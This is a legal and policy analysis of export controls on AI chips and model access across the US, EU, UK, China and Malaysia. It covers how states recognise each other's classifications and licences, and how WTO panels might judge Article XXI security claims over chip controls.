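The regimes differ more sharply on renting chips. If a German operator rents 800 H200s in Frankfurt to a carmaker in Shenzhen, the American data-centre control can require a licence. The EU's dual-use regulation has no such threshold, and its export controls don't apply if the chips stay in Frankfurt. The regulation does restrict "technical assistance" for certain weapons and military uses, and it defines the term to include technical services in general. An authority might therefore try to apply the restriction to computing power for a weapons programme,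 but a carmaker's ordinary work would be unaffected.

The EU has regulated remote access through sanctions instead. In October 2025 it banned providing AI services and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. Because the ban specifies the customers and the services, nobody has to decide whether answering a query counts as exporting the model.

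American control over access affects Europeans. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to them without warning or contractual remedy. Neither the EU nor the UK could have prevented this by classifying the models differently.

### The same server, different customers

The American licence requirement for advanced chips applies to Chinese-owned companies in any foreign country, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, but European list controls depend mainly on the place of delivery.

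Suppose the Shenzhen carmaker has a subsidiary in Osaka. EU law would probably let a German supplier send the subsidiary an H200 server under EU001, a general authorisation that covers most listed items for nine destinations, including Japan and the United States. The supplier would still need an American licence because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese.

The UK and the United States are close allies but treat Singapore differently as an export destination. In June 2026 the UK extended its main open licence for dual-use items to Singapore, South Korea, Chile and Uruguay, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026). Exporters can use an open licence without applying for each shipment, and the government expected the change to save more than 500 applications a year. Five months later the United States named Singapore as having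 a high risk of diversion. If the British licence covers 4A507, a London exporter could use it to send a server to Singapore, while BIS would want to review the same shipment.

The British and US governments may have the same facts about Singapore, and each can defend its decision. The British licence was meant to ease routine trade in a wide range of products, most of which have nothing to do with AI, whereas BIS was trying to stop chips from being smuggled to China.

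### China as exporter and buyer

China controls some AI technology by subject instead of by performance. Its catalogue of restricted technologies has included speech recognition, AI interfaces and personalised recommendation since August 2020. The government added these while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. Under the new restrictions, ByteDance needed permission to transfer the app's recommendation algorithm.

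The American data-centre control exempts recommender systems, while China restricts their export. The American concern is what a Chinese company could do with the chips, and recommending products to shoppers is fairly harmless. China was protecting a commercially valuable algorithm, and controlling its export also gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok.

It is unclear how the catalogue applies to large language models. A model's interface or speech functions might match an entry, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot regularly publish their models' weights. The authorities either don't think the entries cover these models or have chosen not to enforce those entries. China's export control law also applies when a Chinese citizen or company provides a controlled item to a foreigner, even if the item never crosses a border, much like a deemed export. In January 2026 the commerce ministry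 said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with China's export rules.

China has discouraged chip purchases that the United States was willing to allow. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, about two weeks after the company said American officials would let sales resume. In January 2026, as BIS eased its policy on the H200, Chinese customs officers were reportedly told not to let the chip in. Later that month Beijing reportedly approved a first batch for several large companies. A buyer in China may therefore need Beijing's approval for an H200 as well as an American licence.

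China did not use a published list with a threshold, so Nvidia can't calculate whether Beijing will accept a chip the way it can calculate whether the chip meets the American limits. The Chinese government probably wants to keep this discretion so it can support Chinese chipmakers without leaving its AI companies short of computing power.

The two policies also give each government little control over what happens after export. BIS requires Chinese recipients of H200s to screen remote users. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* objects that only Chinese companies can enforce that screening once the chips are in China, and that BIS has almost no leverage over those companies.

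### Which differences are mistakes?

If two authorities apply the same control list entry to the same facts and reach different results, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, but both can be right if their entries differ.

| Kind of difference | Example | Mistake or policy? |
|---|---|---|
| List entry | The A100 is listed in the United States but below the EU's threshold | Policy: the governments chose different limits |
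| Technical measure | A B300 server exceeds the TPP limit but not the APP limit | Neither calculation is wrong; APP is a poor measure of AI performance |
| Definition of export | Answering a foreigner's query | A legal question that each country may answer differently |
| Destination | Singapore qualifies for a British open licence but is on the American diversion-risk list | Policy: a judgment about risk and cost |
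| Purpose of the control | The United States exempts recommender systems; China restricts the technology | Policy: the governments want to protect different things |

Real classification mistakes are narrower. An exporter might copy the doubled speed from an Nvidia datasheet and classify a chip under the entry when it belongs outside it. An official might follow the faulty European example and put an A100 in 3A501.a.16. Two Wassenaar members might disagree about whether the chips in an H200 server share memory. An engineer could resolve the datasheet error and the memory dispute, and the A100 error only requires correcting a number.

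Such mistakes are easiest to identify inside the EU, where 27 national authorities apply one list. If the German authority found that an A100 was unlisted and another member state's authority disagreed, they couldn't both be right. If US and EU authorities gave those two answers, the disagreement would reflect their different thresholds.

Two governments can agree on what an API user receives and still disagree about whether access counts as an export. That is a question for legislators or courts, and a government that wants to control access has a reason to read the definition broadly, as Commerce did in June 2026. A European authority with the same evidence and worries about the model would have had to start from a different legal definition.

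## Does one state accept another's classification?

States seldom accept each other's classifications. They copy list entries from one another, and some honour a partner's licences or waive their own, but an exporter with an official US ruling usually has to classify the same chip again in Germany or Japan.

"Recognition" can mean any of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the second state accepts | Example | What the exporter still has to do |
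|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list | The wording of an entry | Wassenaar's lists | Classify the item and get any licence in each state |
| Accepted ruling | A foreign authority's finding that an item does or doesn't match | No general scheme for AI chips | Get a licence if the entry requires one |
| Accepted licence | A foreign authority's permission to export | Licences inside the EU | Nothing more under the second state's export controls for that shipment |
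| Waiver for equivalent controls | That the partner controls the same item well enough | The American exception of 2024 | Follow the partner's law, and get a new licence for most onward sales |

Governments probably find it easier to accept a foreign licence than a foreign classification ruling. A licence covers particular transactions, but accepting a ruling lets foreign officials interpret the state's own control list for every later sale of the product.

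### EU licences

The EU's dual-use regulation goes furthest in requiring states to recognise each other's licences. The authority in the exporter's country normally decides on the application, and its authorisation is valid throughout the EU. If a Munich company sells a server with H200 chips to a university in Brazil and ships it through Rotterdam, Germany's export authority, BAFA, issues the licence and Dutch customs must honour it.

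The Dutch can hold the server if they suspect that BAFA lacked relevant information or that circumstances have changed. They must then consult BAFA, which has 10 working days to reply, or 30 in exceptional cases. If BAFA stands by its licence or doesn't answer, the Dutch must release the server.

Other members have more influence before BAFA issues the licence. If the server is in a Polish warehouse when the company applies, BAFA must consult the Polish authority and accept any objection it raises. If another member, such as France, has already refused an essentially identical sale, BAFA must consult that member's authority but can still approve the sale, as long as it explains its decision to the Commission and the other members.

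Some exports don't require a national authority to decide on an application. Exporters anywhere in the Union can make them under the regulation's Union general export authorisations, such as EU001, if they meet the conditions. Brazil isn't among EU001's nine destinations, so the Munich company has to apply to BAFA. The company also needs an American licence, because the November 2026 rule covers H200s going to Brazil.

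### Articles 9 and 10

Article 9 of the regulation allows a member state to control items for reasons of public security or human rights even if they aren't on the common list. Finland does this with graphics processors. The Commission publishes the national lists of such items.

Article 10 lets other members require a licence based on such an entry. Suppose a Czech company wants to export graphics processors that are on Finland's list but not on the common one. It needs a licence under Article 10 only if the Czech authority tells it that the chips are or may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. Without that notice, the company can export the chips unless another control applies, while a competitor in Helsinki needs a licence for the same sale.

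Article 10 lets the Czech government use Finland's entry instead of writing its own, but it doesn't make Finnish decisions binding on Czech officials. They decide whether to send the notice and whether to grant the licence. They would presumably consider Finland's interpretation of its own entry, but the regulation doesn't require them to follow it.

### When two EU members classify the same chip differently

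The regulation has no procedure for settling a disagreement between two authorities about the common list. National officials can discuss it in a coordination group chaired by the Commission, but the group can't overrule them.

Suppose that in early 2026 BAFA told a German dealer that Nvidia's A100 was below the EU threshold, while the Italian authority, relying on the faulty worked example in the list, told an Italian dealer that the chip was above it. Each dealer would have had to go by its own authority's answer. A ruling from the Court of Justice would have come too late for most sales.

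A company with branches in both countries would be tempted to sell through Germany. It could normally move the chips from Milan to Munich without a licence, because the regulation restricts transfers between members only for the most sensitive items. To prevent such detours, however, Italy may require a licence for the transfer if the company knows that the chips are going on to a destination outside the Union, Italy requires a licence for exporting them there, and no processing is planned on the way.

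A ruling that a chip is unlisted may also protect an exporter less at a foreign port than a licence would. BAFA's *Nullbescheid*, its decision that an export needs no licence, binds German customs. But the regulation makes authorisations valid throughout the Union, and it doesn't clearly do the same for decisions that no authorisation is needed. Dutch customs might therefore examine the classification themselves when the chip passes through Rotterdam.

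### The American exception for equivalent controls

BIS's September 2024 controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and several other items require a licence for every destination. Because several partners had similar controls, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which waives the licence for countries whose own controls have "equivalent technical parameters".

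BIS decides item by item which countries qualify for License Exception IEC and publishes the list as a table. The 2 December 2024 version, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), names 14 partner countries for quantum computers but only six for the cryogenic cooling systems in entry 3A904. Japan is among the 14 but not the six, so an American company can send a quantum computer to Tokyo under the exception but needs a licence to send a listed cooling system, although BIS presumes approval for Japan. The table doesn't list South Korea for any item.

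A country that passes an equivalent law qualifies for the exception only after BIS adds it to the table, because section 740.24 refers to a dated version of that table. Finland qualified 11 days after the rule took effect and Norway in November 2024. The exception was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740*, and Holland & Knight don't mention it among the exceptions that BIS removed that November.

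The waiver doesn't give legal effect to a partner's rulings or licences. Suppose a German laboratory buys an American quantum computer under the exception and later gets BAFA's permission to sell it to Brazil. The laboratory would still need an American licence for that sale, because Brazil isn't in the table, and BIS would review the application case by case. Even if BAFA had found that the machine didn't match the European entry, BIS would apply the American one.

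The table includes neither 3A090 nor 4A090, so the exception doesn't cover AI chips or servers. Adding them would make little difference to close allies today. An H200 going to a German-owned company in Germany normally needs no American licence unless the chip will serve Chinese customers on a large scale, and a matching German list entry wouldn't remove that concern. The EU's 2025 entry probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because BIS expects a partner's parameters to "substantially align" with its own, and that entry had a higher TPP threshold and no density test.

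BIS once waived AI chip licences for allies, but only on paper. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for 18 partners in the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. Ten of the partners were EU members, and the EU had no common entry for AI chips until ten months later. BIS therefore seems to have chosen the countries because it trusted them rather than because their control lists matched its own.

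### The AUKUS exemption

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have gone further for weapons technology through their security partnership, AUKUS. Since September 2024, the State Department's arms export regulations have let approved organisations in the three countries exchange many defence items and services without individual licences. Congress allowed this only if Australia and the UK had export controls comparable to American ones and gave American exporters a similar exemption. In August 2024, the State Department certified that both countries met these conditions, after Australia amended its law to ease trade with its two partners and tighten controls on passing technology to others.

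BIS compares technical parameters one item at a time, whereas the AUKUS certification covers a country's whole control system. But the AUKUS exemption applies only to authorised recipients, and the State Department excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies. An exporter must still classify its product under the US Munitions List to find out whether it is excluded, so even these close allies don't simply accept each other's classifications.

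The exemption doesn't cover commercial AI chips, which are on the Commerce Department's list. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had separately removed many of its licence requirements for Australia and the UK in April 2024.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

The United States waives a licence requirement under the equivalent-controls exception because a partner has its own. But it also uses the foreign direct product rule to apply its classification to goods made in other countries, including partner countries, even if their governments disagree.

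Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that US export controls may apply to a product that never enters the United States just because its manufacturer used American design software or equipment based on American technology. The foreign-produced direct product rule has several versions. Each covers a specific combination of items, destinations, users or uses, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

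Suppose an Austrian company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 5,400, and a Taiwanese foundry makes it on American equipment. The chip was below the threshold in the EU's 2025 entry, but it is above the American threshold of 4,800, so it belongs in 3A090.a. Sending it from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned company now requires an American licence, even if Austria had ruled that the chip was unlisted.

BIS has applied the rule most broadly to chipmaking machines. Since December 2024, the rule can cover a foreign machine that contains a single American chip, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every such machine does. But the new licence requirements exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, though not South Korea, apparently because BIS expected the exempted countries to control the machines themselves.

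Most allies couldn't respond with a similar rule of their own. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* (2025) finds that allies can generally control advanced chips but often have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or the Entity List. American classifications also affect trade without any foreign government's agreement, because manufacturers want to keep buying American technology. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

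### Malaysia's permit for AI chips

Malaysia has incorporated US classification into its own law. On 14 July 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that high-performance AI chips of US origin needed a permit to leave or pass through the country. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) described the requirement as closing a regulatory gap while the ministry considered adding the chips to its control list.

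MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) copies the American TPP and performance density limits for processors into a Malaysian code, 3U090, and puts servers under 4U090. It also copies the American worked example, without the mistake that the EU and the UK made. If BIS changes its thresholds, 3U090 will not change until Malaysia amends it.

In Malaysia, permit applicants must attach the manufacturer's classification of the chip and the re-export licence from its country of origin. Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, exporters should use the ECCN as a reference and attach the American re-export licence "if applicable". Malaysian officials then decide for themselves whether a permit is needed. A Kuala Lumpur company that resells an H200 abroad may therefore need approval from both the American and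 Malaysian governments, whereas under mutual recognition it would have to apply to only one.

The documents differ on which exports are covered. The directive relies on section 12 of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, a catch-all for unlisted items. Under that section, an exporter must give 30 days' notice if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are for weapons of mass destruction. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, concludes that on a plain reading other exporters needn't notify anyone. But the ministry says in its statement that all exports of US-origin chips need a permit, and in its guideline it tells exporters to submit an assessment form whenever a chip meets the thresholds or they can't tell whether it does. The law firm also notes that the directive isn't limited to American chips,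 so a powerful Chinese chip could match 3U090 too.

This uncertainty could affect the case of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips found in Shanghai. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said the rack had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, when the directive was already in force. Knowingly breaking section 12 carries up to 10 years in prison. But anyone who sent the rack from Malaysia to China for ordinary commercial AI work could argue that they had no reason to suspect a weapons programme and so had no duty to notify. The ministry could point to its press statement, but a court would probably give more weight to the Act. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop physical re-exports, which fits the narrower reading.

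Malaysia could avoid the problem by adding the chips to its Strategic Items List, because listed items need a permit whatever their suspected use. As of April 2026, the latest amendment to the list had taken effect six weeks before the directive, according to MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*. In July 2026 Malaysia notified the measure to the WTO as "non-automatic" licensing, meaning the government can refuse a permit. The WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records that Malaysia cited the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT as one justification.

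Since the November rule, Malaysia has moved closer to applying American law directly. Its deputy trade minister said the government had directed data centres that use chips of five nanometres or below to follow BIS's rule. The government has also promised to tell operators not to serve companies that the United States has blacklisted, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

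A planned Malaysian disclosure law may go further than the 2025 directive. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as saying that data centres will have to declare only graphics processors subject to American export controls. If the law defines the duty that way, BIS will be able to change what data centres must declare by amending its own list.

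Malaysia still makes its own findings about violations. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that a deputy minister promised an "independent review" under Malaysian law of alleged re-exports.

### Why governments refuse recognition

One objection to recognition is that it makes a country dependent on another state's policy decisions. Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States has an article on aligning export controls, and an opposition member of parliament asked whether Malaysia would have to follow new American sanctions on China, its largest trading partner. The ministry had earlier said that a neighbouring article would require Malaysia to act only on shared concerns. A government can also limit its dependence by copying one entry as it stands on a given date, as Malaysia did with 3U090, though the copy won't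 reflect later changes.

Governments also worry that exporters will apply to the most lenient authority. The EU reduces this risk by requiring exporters to apply in their home country and letting member states restrict transfers meant to avoid a licence. These rules depend on a common regulation and court, which the United States and Malaysia don't share.

A state that honours foreign licences must also be able to check whether exporters comply with them. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and on 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Singapore's authorities received little information or help from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation.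 But this lack of information exists with or without recognition, and the two governments could reduce it by sharing customer and licence records.

The main difficulty for the United States is that allies' controls cover fewer transactions. If BIS waived its requirements for every country with a matching chip entry, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Osaka might be able to buy H200s that its parent can't. BIS could avoid this by waiving only destination-based requirements and keeping those based on ownership and end use. The November rule already has much the same result for most close allies.

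When states disagree about risk, as Britain and the United States do over Singapore, they have good reason to refuse each other's licences but little reason to repeat each other's measurements. BIS could accept BAFA's figures for a chip's speed and silicon area and still apply its own thresholds. The exporter would then prove those facts only once, although BIS would still have to decide questions of interpretation, such as what counts as a "logic die".

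## Can a trade tribunal judge whether a control is about security?

If Malaysia thinks the American licence requirement for AI chips is unjustified, it can complain to the WTO. A panel, usually of three trade experts, would decide whether the requirement breaks the GATT and, if so, whether the security exception in Article XXI excuses it. Every WTO panel that has ruled on the exception has held that panels may check some of a government's security claims. The United States rejects that view. It can also stop a ruling against it from taking effect by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal.

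### Why a licence requirement can break Article XI

Article XI of the GATT generally bans export restrictions and mentions export licences by name. A licence that officials issue automatically, for example to collect statistics, is not a restriction, but one they can refuse or delay can be. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, describes a 1988 case in which Japan took up to three months to license semiconductor exports, and the panel treated the delays as a restriction. In 1999 another panel held that India's discretionary import licences were restrictions by nature, since officials might not permit some imports. On this reasoning, BIS's licence requirement for an H200 going to Malaysia breaks Article XI even if BIS approves every application.

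The United States could answer that Article XI was aimed at quotas, and that "export licences" means permits for sharing out a quota. In a dispute over Chinese rare earths, the United States, the EU and Japan used Article XI against China's quotas but not against its rules on which companies could export. But WTO members decided in 2012 that each must notify and justify all its quantitative restrictions, and the WTO's guidance lists the security exception as a possible justification. Malaysia did this in July 2026 for its own chip permit.

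Jaffe knows of no such American notification and thinks it is a surprisingly close question whether there is a breach. The case for a breach seems stronger, because Article XXI expressly covers the arms trade, and governments would hardly have needed that exception if licensing arms exports did not count as a restriction.

A complainant could add a claim under Article I, which requires a member to give all other members the same treatment. The United States lets an ordinary German company receive an H200 without a licence but requires one for an ordinary Malaysian company. No panel has ruled on whether Article I applies to security export controls.

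### What Article XXI(b) says

Article XXI(b) lets a member break the GATT's other rules by an action "which it considers necessary" to protect its "essential security interests", provided that the action falls under one of three clauses:

- The nuclear clause covers action relating to fissionable materials.
- The military-supply clause covers action relating to traffic in arms, and to traffic in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
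- The emergency clause covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The first panel to interpret these words was the WTO panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). It divided the decisions between the government and itself as follows.

| Words | Meaning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| "which it considers necessary" | Whether the state needs the measure | The state |
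| "essential security interests" | Protecting territory and people from external threats, and keeping order at home | Mostly the state, in good faith |
| "relating to" | A close and genuine link between the measure and the nuclear materials or military traffic | The panel |
| "taken in time of" | The state acted during the war or emergency | The panel |
| "war or other emergency in international relations" | Armed conflict, the threat of it, a serious crisis, or general instability in or around a state | The panel |

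The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has a similar exception in Article XIV *bis*. Its military clause covers services supplied directly or indirectly for "provisioning a military establishment", and its emergency clause uses the same words as the GATT's.

### The argument that only the state may judge

The United States reads "which it considers" as governing the whole sentence, including the three clauses. A state would then decide for itself whether there is an emergency or whether a shipment supplies an army. In *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* (2019), a submission from the Office of the US Trade Representative, the government argued that once a state invoked Article XXI, a panel could only note the invocation. It calls such disputes "non-justiciable" because, in its view, no legal standard exists for judging how a state assesses its own security.

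*The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) explains that the American position still leaves other states one kind of claim, called a non-violation claim. The state bringing it argues that a lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect from the treaty. If the claim succeeds, the other side doesn't have to withdraw the measure, but the two should agree on some adjustment, such as lower tariffs on other goods.

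The panel in the Russian case rejected the American reading mainly because it would make the three clauses ineffective. The clauses limit when a state may use the exception, and they would have little effect if that state alone could decide whether it had met them. The panel also looked at how the United States drafted the exception in 1947. The American delegates disagreed among themselves about whether each state should make the final decision, and those who feared abuse won a vote. One of them then told the other countries that an exception for any measure relating to security would permit "anything under the sun".

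The drafting history does give the United States some support. When Australia asked whether states could bring disputes about the exception, the same delegation said they could, but that nobody could claim an action within the exception violated the treaty. An affected state could still seek "redress of some kind". This fits the American argument about non-violation claims, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of who decides whether an action is within the exception.

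A 1949 export control case is similarly ambiguous. Czechoslovakia complained about American licensing of exports to Eastern Europe. It objected that Washington was restricting anything that might add to "war potential", which could mean almost all of industry, whereas the treaty mentions only military establishments. The other members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, without examining whether the licences broke Article I. Russia later cited the case to argue that security is outside the trade system. But the members voted on whether the United States had justified its licences, which they would not have needed to do if invoking Article XXI ended the matter. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) counts the dispute among the evidence that the exception is not entirely self-judging.

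### Four disputes, one win for the defending state

Ukraine brought the Russian case over Russia's restrictions on its trade with Central Asia. From 2016 Russia required lorries and trains from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to go through Belarus and use seals and registration cards, and it barred some goods altogether. Russia said very little in its defence. It described the emergency as a hypothetical situation and pointed to a paragraph in which Ukraine itself had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

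The panel accepted that there was an emergency because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict, and it made no difference who had caused it. The panel then asked whether the transit rules were so remote from the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them for its security. It found that they were not, so Russia won. The panel added that the further a situation is from war, the more detail a state must give about its security interests.

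Saudi Arabia's security defence succeeded only in part in 2020. The country had cut all ties with Qatar three years earlier, and a pirate broadcaster was showing a Qatari sports network's programmes there. The network could not get Saudi lawyers to represent it, and the authorities didn't prosecute the pirates. The panel applied the identical exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. It accepted that there was an emergency and that keeping Qataris out of Saudi courts and law offices might plausibly protect the country. It found no such connection for the failure to prosecute, which also harmed rights holders from outside Qatar.

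The United States lost the other two disputes in December 2022. In 2018 it had imposed extra duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained. It argued mainly that Article XXI was self-judging and raised the emergency clause only near the end. According to *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022), the emergency it apparently meant was the world's excess steelmaking capacity. In its report on China's complaint, the WTO (2022) panel found no emergency within the meaning of the treaty, so the exception didn't excuse the duties.

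In the remaining case, the United States had required goods made in Hong Kong to be labelled "China" after China tightened its control over the territory in 2020. The panel did not rule out that human rights concerns could amount to an emergency. But it held that an emergency requires a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states, and found that relations had not deteriorated that far.

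These rulings give a government wide freedom to choose its measures but tightly limit when it can declare an emergency. They are less useful for AI chips because none of the panels had to apply the military-supply clause.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

A panel report takes legal effect when the WTO's members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless a party appeals. An appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body rules. The Appellate Body has been unable to take new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its members. In May 2026, 130 WTO members proposed for the 97th time to start filling the vacancies, according to EIN Presswire's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures* (2026). The United States has since refused for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection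 For 100th Time*.

WTO members adopted the report on the dispute between Russia and Ukraine on 26 April 2019, after neither country appealed. Saudi Arabia appealed the report on its dispute with Qatar, and the two countries ended that dispute in 2022 without the report being adopted. The United States appealed the four metals reports and the report on labels in January 2023, and those five reports have had no legal effect since.

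The United States used the same method in February 2026, after China won a case over American tax credits for clean energy. EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles; US appeals tax credits report* (2026) reports that the chair took adoption of the report off the agenda on the day of the meeting, and that China protested that the United States was appealing to a body that doesn't function.

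Some members have agreed to let arbitrators hear appeals between them instead. China, the EU, Japan and Singapore take part, but the United States doesn't. China could therefore get a final ruling on the EU's chip entry more easily than on the earlier American one.

### China's case against the chip controls

China requested WTO consultations with the United States on 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip rule (dispute DS615). China claims that the controls break Articles I and XI of the GATT, and also relies on the WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. It says the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements.

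One of China's complaints is that the United States used is-informed letters to tell certain chip companies to apply for licences before it had published the requirement. The GATT requires members to publish trade rules of general application promptly.

The United States agreed to consultations but replied that national security is a political matter that the WTO can't review. It let Taiwan join the consultations but refused Russia. China expanded its complaint in 2023 and again in January 2025, after new American controls on chips and chipmaking.

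China could have asked for a panel 60 days after requesting consultations. It had not done so by April 2026, when Jaffe published his analysis, and no later request is known. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the dispute as pending. China may see little use in winning, because the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals. China also restricts mineral exports for security reasons, so a strict ruling could be used against it.

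There seems to be no later WTO case about controls on AI chips. China has brought a dispute against India over information technology goods, but it concerns tariffs and subsidies. When the US moved in June 2026 to close what it called loopholes, China's commerce ministry urged it to "correct its wrong practices", according to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). The closest earlier case also ended without a ruling. South Korea complained in 2019 about Japan's export licensing for three products, including chemicals used in chipmaking, and withdrew the complaint in 2023.

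### An H200 server for a carmaker

If BIS refused a licence to send an H200 server to the carmaker in Shenzhen and China took the case to a panel, the panel would probably find a breach of Article XI and then consider the security exception.

The United States should have little trouble satisfying the opening words of Article XXI(b). Slowing China's military modernisation is a recognisable security interest, and refusing to sell China advanced chips is a plausible way to do that. China would point to the Export Control Reform Act, which also refers to keeping American leadership in science and manufacturing. The panel in the Russian case warned against relabelling trade interests as security. But a state can have both aims, and a measure passes the plausibility test as long as it could serve the security one.

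China might also argue that BIS now considers sales of H200s to Chinese civilians, so a total refusal can't be necessary. This argument fails under the panels' reading, which lets the United States alone decide what is necessary.

The emergency clause is harder to satisfy. Relations between the United States and China are tense, but the two countries still trade on a huge scale. In November 2025 the United States suspended one of its export rules for a year in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. Governments that exchange such concessions are some way from a near-breakdown in relations. An attack on Taiwan would change the answer immediately, even for the same chip. If the same server were going to Russia, the United States could already make a strong case based on the war in Ukraine.

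Jaffe therefore thinks the United States would do better with the military-supply clause. The clause covers goods that reach an army "indirectly", and it refers to "a military establishment", so it includes a foreign one. Jaffe cites reports that the Chinese military has obtained ordinary commercial Nvidia chips despite the controls. He also draws on a test proposed by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely the item is to reach a military, how sensitive and how widely used it is, and whether the state imposing the control is involved in military tension.

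China's best answer is that the clause refers to the purpose of the trade. The carmaker wants the server to design cars. A rule against military buyers, or against dealers who supply them, plainly relates to military traffic. A rule covering every company headquartered in China relates to it only if diversion is common enough, or hard enough to detect, that officials can't tell military buyers from civilian ones. BIS could support that claim with its smuggling cases. Its case would be weaker if it had already approved similar servers for other Chinese carmakers, because those approvals would show that it can tell the buyers apart.

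Malaysia would have a somewhat better case than China, because the United States would have to show that a restriction on all locally owned Malaysian companies relates to supplying another country's military. The rack found in Shanghai is evidence of diversion, but a panel would want to know how often diversion happens.

### Does it help that the chip is on a control list?

The server's listing under 4A090 shows that it contains chips above a certain speed or density. This supports a claim that a military could use it, which is one part of Ikeda's test. But the listing is not evidence about the buyer, since an identical server in a Berlin hospital has the same ECCN.

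For the emergency clause, the classification is simply irrelevant. The H200 was in 3A090.a before any given crisis and will be there after it.

A listing can help a government argue that a control protects its essential security interests, because it shows that the government publicly identified the risk and tied the control to a technical measure. The EU and the UK have since listed similar chips, which makes it harder to dismiss the American entry as protectionism. But governments choose thresholds as a matter of policy. In 2025 the A100 was above the American limit and below the European one, although its military usefulness was the same in both places. BIS's stated reasons for controlling 3A090 are regional stability and anti-terrorism, while it uses its "national security" label mainly for items agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Even an agreed Wassenaar entry would not be enough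 by itself because, according to Jaffe, the WTO expects members to justify restrictions under a WTO provision even when they follow from other international commitments.

A state can also succeed when the goods are not on any control list. Russia did so with rules that applied to ordinary road and rail cargo. Army boots are EAR99, meaning they are not on the US control list, but a contract to supply them to an army fits the military-supply clause. The clause depends on that contract, so a shortage of civilian footwear would not satisfy it. Sweden did invoke Article XXI in 1975 for quotas on imported shoes, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Other countries doubted this, and Sweden dropped most of the quotas two years later.

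The listing could become more important if the United States kept its other evidence secret. Article XXI(a) lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Reports on Chinese military procurement would surely qualify. BIS's published entry and its explanation of the thresholds might then be most of the panel's evidence. No panel has yet decided how much a state may withhold and still prove that a clause applies.

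### A customer in Norway who uses the model online

Access to a model through an API is probably a service, so a complaint about it would fall under GATS instead of the GATT. This matters even before the question of security arises, because GATS, unlike the GATT, has no general ban on restricting exports. Its main obligations protect the services and suppliers of other members, whereas the June 2026 letter restricted an American company. Even if Norway showed that its nurses and businesses had lost access to Fable 5, it could struggle to name a rule that the United States had broken.

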